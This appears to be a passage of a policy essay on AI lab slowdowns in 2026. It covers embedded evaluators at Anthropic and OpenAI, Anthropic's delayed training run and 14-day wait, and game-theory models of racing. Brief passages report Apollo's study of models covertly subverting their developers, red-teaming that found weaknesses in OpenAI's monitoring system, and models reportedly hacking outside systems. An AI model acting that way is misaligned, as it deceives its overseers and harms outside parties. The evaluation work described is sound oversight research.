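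Some critics thought METR was too close to the AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought METR had too few people for the job, and pointed out that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had granted METR.

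The complaint about money would be hard to sustain, because METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment beyond free use of the models, and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. The complaint about authority is much stronger. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails on this point because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

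Evaluators also need more than access. In October, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Her company was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation. An evaluator who tests only the model can also miss the effect of the surrounding software, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

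METR published the first large result on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

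METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

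METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, each year AI adds what would have been roughly 0.8 years of progress at the old pace.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding alongside Amodei's appeal, an awkward contrast for him. But the speed-up METR measured began in late 2025 and mostly came before September, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic called for a slowdown and then sped up. It does help explain why Amodei became worried.

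The finding did not obviously hurt Anthropic commercially either. The company was about to sell shares, and an investor could read "twice as fast" as good news. So the fact that Anthropic let METR publish the headline figure is only weak evidence that it would as readily let METR publish a finding that drove customers away.

Readers could not check most of the reasoning. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures help, but outsiders still have to rely on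 METR's account of what the evidence meant, and METR said much of it was open to several interpretations.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee in Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Pip White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the redacted material. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

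Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing trade secrets, but said Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier labs were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

Anthropic can reasonably answer part of this by arguing that if the redacted pages would teach rivals how to go faster, publishing them would undermine the slowdown that Amodei wants. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same pages and could give the same reason. Byrne's request for a confidential copy helps a little to distinguish the two motives, because showing the pages privately to a few legislators is much less likely to speed up OpenAI than publishing them, although any extra reader adds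 some risk.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators too. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary, but all the work has a defined scope. Two of the agreements look like this beside METR's at Anthropic:

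| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
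| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected safety tests, past transcripts | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |

Apollo Research is looking for subversion, meaning a model working covertly against its developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's plan to study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

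METR's part is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

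Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well be valuable, but helping to debug a training run is a different job from telling the public whether the run was safe.

Transluce, a nonprofit and one of the assessors, gives the fullest account of the restrictions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It wrote that its access would not be comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment apart from the computing and equipment it needs for the work. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee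 will also receive the full findings without redactions.

Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including its raw step-by-step reasoning, but cannot publish results about it. This restriction leaves a serious gap if the concern is self-improvement, because a lab can use a model to build its successor long before it sells that model. The board committee will learn what Transluce found, but the public and rivals deciding whether to slow down will not.

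Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise, although it had acted voluntarily and chosen good partners. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, an official but weaker standard that it had signed a few weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that they did.

OpenAI can reply that these are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that would rely on broader access. Starting small is also reasonable when outsiders will handle some of the company's most valuable secrets. But OpenAI had already worked with METR and Apollo, and Anthropic went further a month earlier.

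On 30 September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had cautioned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Both companies have given outsiders some access and resources. There has been no public case yet of an embedded evaluator's finding stopping or changing a training run, which would be the real test of whether the findings carry weight.

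### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

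He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). If METR is right about the pace, companies now make about as much progress in six weeks as they did in twelve weeks in 2025.

That probably overstates the sacrifice. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits, and use the computers for something else. Large training runs also get delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or software that doesn't work yet, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have been ready in November. The delay surely involved some sacrifice, but how much depends on a schedule that only Anthropic has seen.

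The reassignment of staff is easier to believe as a sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical people from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. Such people are scarce, competitors would gladly hire them, and they cannot build a better model while they are fixing a monitoring system. But Anthropic could move them back, and an outsider might not notice.

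Some of the safety work would have been worth doing for purely commercial reasons. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the count doesn't show how serious they were. Good security reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but it also preserves Anthropic's lead, and the company needed to protect its model weights anyway because it had spent the year complaining about Chinese copying and had just sold shares.

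Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it had better classifiers for catching misuse. Holding back a finished model means giving up sales for as long as the pause lasts. But Anthropic had promised since 2023 to have safeguards ready before releasing dangerous models, and a newly listed company would have other reasons to avoid a scandal over misuse of its product.

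Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though prices move for many reasons and one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought.

### The 14-day wait

Constantin reported that Amodei also announced a waiting period. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to work on its successors for 14 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei described it as an experiment and said it may get longer.

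Anthropic's chief executive recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company's own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The Straits Times took the difference as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep up with one another and satisfy investors.

The length of a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. Suppose a lab takes 180 days to get from one frontier model to the next. If the wait simply adds to that time, 14 days makes the cycle about 8% longer, while 60 to 90 days makes it a third to a half longer. If AI cuts the cycle to 30 days, the 14-day wait makes it nearly half as long again, and the 60-to-90-day wait makes it three to four times as long. However fast research became, a lab could complete at most 26 cycles a year under Anthropic's 14-day rule, compared with four to six under the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law.

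A 14-day wait would slow a lab by less than 14 days in practice, because its researchers can carry on with the previous model and lose only the extra help that the new one would have given them. At today's pace of development, that loss is small. Anthropic must also judge for itself which models advance the frontier and which research is meant to improve future models. The second judgment can be difficult, since better tools for debugging code, for example, could serve either safety or capabilities.

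Amodei's ranking of the outcomes gives him a reason for the gap between 14 and 60 days, since a law would make Anthropic's competitors wait too. But the same argument would justify almost any short wait, even one day, and Amodei has not explained why Anthropic should wait 14.

The wait appears among the five principles that Amodei proposed for federal legislation in the same essay:

1. **Risk assessment requirements.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Existing rules concentrate on models that companies release.
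2. **Testing and auditing.** Companies would no longer be the only judges of their own safety.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The arrangement that Anthropic began with METR would become a legal duty.
4. **Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.** A waiting period would keep a new frontier model from being put to work on its successors at once.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also control how quickly the most capable models advance.

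The fourth principle fills a gap in Amodei's June proposal, which would have let the government block a model's release but not necessarily its use inside the lab. The fifth is the most ambitious. It is also the hardest to write into law because somebody has to decide what to limit, as Leicht and Singer had noted in September. Amodei called the set of principles an early outline and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a way to show that the company believed in them. He hopes to formalise those steps over time, but for now the company is free to drop them.

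### New models and new money

The companies kept releasing new models. METR published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for pacing. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI had delayed Astra over its safeguards, but GPT-6 Astra was in use by the autumn and GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, and Google had Gemini 4. According to International Business Times UK (2026), Musk admitted on 10 November that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months.

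A company could release a new model without being hypocritical, because Amodei's definition of pacing lets companies keep training and releasing models if they take enough time to make them safe. The labs had also started work on most of these models before September. Musk's remark is harder to reconcile with his endorsement. He had just agreed to slow down, yet he publicly predicted that he would pass the leader by early 2027, with no condition about safety.

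Google DeepMind gave AI more credit for the lab's progress in November than it had in October. Decrypt (2026) reported in October that the lab had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run the lab day to day since Hassabis stepped back in August, called self-improvement a major factor in Gemini's recent gains. Constantin pointed out that Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on self-improvement the next day.

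There are also signs that progress at OpenAI has sped up. On 22 November the company published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records how well its base models predict OpenAI code they were not trained on. Researchers call the error in these predictions the pretraining loss, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. METR calculated from this data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

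Loss is only loosely related to ability, so a sevenfold speedup on this measure does not mean that models became useful seven times faster. The figure also covers most of 2026, so it cannot show what happened after the endorsements. But it makes the claim that developers have plenty of time harder to believe.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the record, which discloses some training information. Anthropic gives such information as an example of what is too sensitive to share. Mowshowitz called the disclosure "an excellent sign". OpenAI may also have wanted investors to see the curve. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and evidence of a sudden acceleration could help it raise the money.

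At the same time, Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. A private company has more freedom to hold back a product, since it has no public shareholders watching its share price every day. But the postponement delayed only the sale of shares, and with $30 billion from private investors, OpenAI could go on building as before. It was also a bad time for a listing. On the day OpenAI showed developers a range of products designed to act more independently, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

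Anthropic, by contrast, listed on the Nasdaq in November, in what Reuters called a record-breaking debut. It sold shares at $83 each, and the price fell below that within weeks before recovering to almost $99 by the end of the month. In a leaked version of the prospectus, the company had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

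Anthropic told investors that its product might end civilisation, which few companies have ever done. The warning is consistent with what Amodei says elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of restraint, because American companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and doing so protects them from lawsuits. The listing paid for more computing power, and presumably more safety research, but it also gave Anthropic a large new group of owners who may be less willing than Amodei to accept a six-week delay to a model.

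### Resignations and the November statement

Some of the strongest criticism came from former lab employees. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before Amodei's September essay, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

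That combination makes sense if the danger lies in future models. It also makes Coxon's question more pressing. A company whose head of alignment science expects such a risk needs a very good reason to continue, and the reason Anthropic gives is the second-best argument.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports (2026). The delay to Astra supports OpenAI's reply, but the *New York Times* report about ignored warnings supports Robinson's criticism. In his old job, he would have been well placed to see how the company handled bad news.

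On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked other employees to follow, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His advice directly challenges Amodei's race to the top, which depends on careful people choosing the careful company. If many of these people left together, the labs would lose skills they cannot easily replace and some of their respectability. If only the most worried left, the labs could continue at nearly the same speed with fewer people inside to object. A handful of prominent resignations is closer to the second case.

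The broadest attack was on Anthropic, the company that had done the most to call for a slowdown. On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and numbered more than 1,000 within a week.

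The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. A safety researcher might sign because he or she thinks Anthropic is not slowing down enough, and an accelerationist because he or she thinks the company frightens people about a technology it sells. The statement is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatories are unlikely to agree on what the company should do next.

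Twelve days later, Amodei claimed in an essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which is an answer to the charge whether or not he meant it as one. The postponed training run and the transferred staff gave him more recent examples than he had on 18 November. They do not rebut the accusation that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI, since it still plans to start training in January if Anthropic itself judges its safeguards satisfactory.

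## Is being ahead a stable second choice?

In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to start its postponed training run or wait longer. Any leader who wants everyone to slow down faces the same kind of decision, which depends on how likely the others are to slow down too and what happens if they don't. Nobody can measure either precisely, but invented numbers can show which assumptions matter most.

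### How much trust a slowdown takes

The earlier formula gives the trust that a company needs before slowing down pays. Suppose that each side chooses without knowing what the other will do, and that the four outcomes have these illustrative values for us:

| | They slow | They race |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | a = 10 | d = 0 |
| We race | b = 8 | c = 4 |

Slowing pays once the chance that they slow down is greater than:

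p* = (c − d) / ((a − b) + (c − d)) = 4 / (2 + 4) = 2/3

With these values we could gain 2 or lose 4, so the odds that the others slow down must be better than two to one.

If b were 11, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would persuade us to slow down. A leader who says he would slow down if everyone else did is therefore claiming that his payoffs favor slowing down with the others over being the only one still racing. This is easier to believe of a person than of a company, since shareholders might profit greatly from owning the only lab still improving its models.

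The required trust rises quickly with the number of rivals. Suppose there are five, they decide independently, and a single holdout would spoil the slowdown. Each must then be about 92% likely to slow down, because 0.92 to the fifth power is about two thirds. But if four of the five are American and a federal law would bind those four, we need to trust only the law and the remaining rival, and 82% for each is enough. This is one advantage of legislation over private promises. The assumption that a single holdout would spoil the slowdown also matters, since a holdout a year behind the frontier would do less damage than one at the front.

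*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the same condition to identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: greater trust, a larger benefit from joint restraint, little loss for a company that restrains itself alone, little gain for a company that cheats, and the prospect that a race would be bad for everyone. So a leader who publishes convincing evidence of danger may make a slowdown easier by lowering c.

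They thought single-move games probably make cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies deal with one another repeatedly and can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating. But they warned that very rapid progress, with recursive self-improvement as the extreme case, could make the race more like a single-move game, because a company that fell behind might get no chance to respond.

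### What leakage changes

So far, a company that races alone keeps what it gains. Leakage makes this less realistic. If rivals can copy a leader's advances, as American labs have accused Chinese companies of doing through distillation, racing alone is worth less, so let b fall from 8 to 6. Rivals that depend on copying would also have less to copy if the leader slowed down. That makes slowing alone less costly, so let d rise from 0 to 2. These values are illustrative too:

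| Assumption | b | d | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 8 | 0 | 67% |
| Leakage shrinks the prize for leading | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Rivals slow down without a leader to copy | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| Both | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Leakage shrinks the prize, but rivals can carry on alone | 6 | −4 | 67% |

In the last row, rivals have already copied enough to be right behind the leader and no longer need to copy it. If the leader stopped, they would overtake it sooner than they could have without leakage, so d falls and the threshold returns to two thirds. Whether leakage favours slowing down therefore depends mainly on how much rivals still rely on copying, and the evidence on that is poor.

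Leakage can also reduce trust. Suppose a leader needs to be 67% confident in his rivals but is only 50% confident, and then discovers that one of them has been copying his models through thousands of fake accounts. This might lower the confidence he needs from 67% to 33%, but if it also lowers his actual confidence from 50% to 20%, he will still race. The rival's trust may fall too, especially if the leader's government responds by tightening chip controls.

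### A lead of about three months

How long a leader can delay and stay ahead depends on the size of its lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. It uses an index designed for comparisons over time from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 3 December, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Anthropic's six-week delay equals 45% of that gap.

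The percentage depends on the starting date. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and had grown by a day every day since. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date gives a gap of 52 days, and six weeks is 81% of that.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 on another scale. That put it ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. The research group Epoch AI, which has its own index, found that the best downloadable models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private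 ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may measure the gap more accurately.

All these comparisons leave out models the public can't use. Raschka noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the models that labs use internally matter most for self-improvement. A Chinese lab could also have a better model than those it publishes.

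A six-week delay at Anthropic also does not set America back six weeks, because OpenAI and Google can keep working. Anthropic delayed the start of a training run, which may not delay the release of a model by the same amount. The comparison is still useful for scale. In 2025, Amodei imagined America using six months of a two-year lead for safety, which would not be possible with a three-month lead.

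### Why a leader might not use its lead

An early mathematical model of the race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), helps explain why a short lead is hard to use. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

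A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ:

1. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ.
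2. Overtaking is then worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the runner-up.
4. The runner-up stays behind if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level no higher than Δ/e without losing its place.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6.

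This supports Amodei's belief that a bigger lead leaves more room for safety, but it also weakens the case for his strategy. How carefully a company behaves depends on its lead as well as its character, so a responsible company in a close race may act much like an irresponsible one. And America gains nothing from a bigger lead if the measures that produce it make China more hostile in the same proportion, because Δ/e stays the same.

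Some experimental evidence suggests that competition changes behaviour in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and brought more immediate rewards, but it added to a risk that could eventually reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. The results suggested that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, along with people's appetite for risk. However, each participant's unsafe choices endangered only that participant, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, so real developers might behave differently.

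Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67% if every team knows them all. With five teams, those chances rise to 80% and 83%.

These results depend on the strong assumption that the smallest advantage wins the whole race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, varied how decisive a small lead is and found that races are usually more dangerous when it is more decisive. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains why information can help as well as harm. Rivals who learn they are far apart may compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners to win.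 The leading American labs are close, so the second effect may well be larger for them.

Armstrong's race also has a finish, but Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that case, a company that plans to use its lead just before the critical moment may never find the right time, because there will always be another model to build. However, they also cited earlier research suggesting that perpetual races tend to leave one company far in front, which gives it less reason to trade safety for speed.

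### When pacing can last

The question behind the newest of these models comes directly from Amodei's September proposal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can develop its technology at any speed up to a maximum, and can stop or restart at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

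The result depends on how dangerous racing is, measured as a rate of disaster. For one set of values in the model, racing is the only stable outcome if that rate is below 0.5. If it is above 1, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can last, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. This middle range is the assurance game again, except that the companies can watch and respond to each other over time.

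In an example with a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down until a rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. But a leader that is sure its rival will never slow down still prefers to race.

When pacing works in this model, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research. The leader therefore loses its lead, whereas Amodei hopes to slow down without giving up a commercial advantage. If safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever. The leader may therefore refuse to wait when safety research needs the most time.

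Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can use a new model internally for months before anyone else learns of it, it can build a large lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, pacing may last only if that delay is short enough.

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the companies cared about harm to everyone else as well as their own lost profits. But the companies in their model agree on how dangerous the technology is, unlike real ones. If Zuckerberg thinks the danger is much lower than Amodei does, Meta could see racing as the only sensible choice even if Anthropic doesn't.

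Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied companies that can't restart once they stop. Each is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If the companies have little confidence that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate confidence, they might stop immediately or race until disaster. With high confidence, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

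When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make companies less likely to stop. A company that will quickly see its rival stop has a reason to let the rival go first, and if both think this way, neither stops. Leaders who say they would pause if everyone else did could end up waiting for each other in the same way. But once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

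### The argument that racing defeats itself

The second-best argument rests on the premise that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this same premise implies that racing is extremely dangerous. Rivals that believed it would have good reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeded. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

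They conclude that countries are in a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, and that those who call an American victory the second-best option are confused. In their example, a country gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it cooperates alone. (The table in their paper appears to swap the 2 and the 0, but this order fits their description.) By the formula, slowing down is the better choice once the chance that the other side cooperates exceeds one ninth. They argue from this that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

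The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman rate winning the race only slightly above a mutual race. If racing alone is worth 8, because a careful winner might avoid all three dangers, the threshold rises to one third. If a mutual race is also worth 4, it returns to two thirds. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be far worse than any other outcome listed could set d at −20, keep the other original numbers and get a threshold of 72%. Both sides can consider a joint slowdown best, so they mainly disagree about how bad it would be to win, lose or keep racing.

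Their critique also depends on the premise about decisive military advantage. They fairly apply it to Amodei, quoting his 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The critique is weaker against someone who thinks AI will strengthen armies and economies gradually, though that person also has less reason to fear coming second.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a prisoner's dilemma and changes it one step at a time. At first, each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The paper then lowers the payoff when both race to 1, because haste increases the risk of catastrophe. If development goes twice as fast, for example, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

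They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They argue that a small lead may not let one country dominate another, and that rivals can shrink the lead by stealing weights, copying models or sabotaging data centres. Racing is then no better than restraint if the other side holds back, so they say it is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in the strict sense. Racing is still better if the other side races, so under the formula a country should slow down only if it is completely certain that the other will. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead, the required probability would fall to two thirds. They warn against relying heavily on the exact numbers, and much of their case depends on their other claim, that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

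Later work has added to the case for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

### Several companies cannot all be ahead

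"Only we race" ranks second, but a company that races gets that outcome only if the others slow down. Chip controls might slow China, but not other American labs. If there is a 20% chance that the others slow down, racing is worth 4.8 with the original values, much closer to the 4 of a general race than to the 8 of being the only one racing. In practice, a leader who says that the second-best option is to stay ahead is mostly choosing the third-best outcome.

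The argument can also justify racing by every company that believes itself the most responsible. Suppose that in a general race, leading is worth 6 and trailing is worth 3. Four evenly matched companies would each expect 3.75, and each would need to be 65% confident that the others would slow down before doing so itself. A company certain of leading would expect 6 and need to be 75% confident. If all four are certain, at least three are wrong, and all four are less willing to slow down than they should be.

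OpenAI's 2018 charter addressed this problem by promising to help a responsible rival that was about to win. Without such a promise, two careful companies can pressure each other even if no careless company is close behind. Armstrong's model suggests that each would then become less careful, which undermines the premise that the world is safer with either of them in front.

### How rivals might respond

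The formula for p* treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, and so do the premises that someone will build the technology anyway and that rivals would not hold back if one company did. But rivals can often see what a company does and respond to it, so Askell and colleagues suggest using the chance that others will cooperate if the company does, and the chance that they won't if it doesn't.

If the others will definitely race when we race, then racing is worth 4, and slowing is worth 10 times the chance that they follow our example. A 40% chance is enough to make slowing worthwhile, compared with 67% when our choice has no effect on theirs. With the more favourable leakage values, 25% is enough.

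Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such influence is likely. They decline to say whether a country should race if its opponent is certain to race no matter what, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. In 2025, they argued that limited government investment and the many frontier models with published weights showed there was no true race to AGI yet, so believing in a race could help to cause one.

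Later events have weakened that part of their argument, at least for companies. By late 2026, a Chinese model was only about three months behind by one measure, and America's leading labs were openly competing. But rivals can compete hard and still respond to restraint. OpenAI, for example, followed Anthropic in letting outside evaluators in, though on narrower terms. China has made no comparable response, so the case for leading by example is stronger between American companies than between countries.

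### Would it be harder to cooperate later?

Amodei wanted America to negotiate from a position of strength, which assumes that a deal will still be available once America has a large lead. He has some good reasons for patience, since evidence of danger may become more convincing as models improve, and a country that is clearly losing may be more willing to bargain.

However, trust tends to build or erode in what Askell and colleagues describe as virtuous and vicious cycles, where the more trust a company shows, the more it receives. A company that spent years widening its lead might find that it could not safely go further. It would then need help from the rival it had been trying to hold back, and that rival would have good reason to suspect a trick.

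The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this damage had already begun by 2025. It says America's belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage had turned AI into a zero-sum contest and blocked progress on international safety rules. It also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between America and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

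The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because the two governments began it despite years of chip controls. But talking about incidents is much easier than agreeing to slow down.

### How little safety rules may cost

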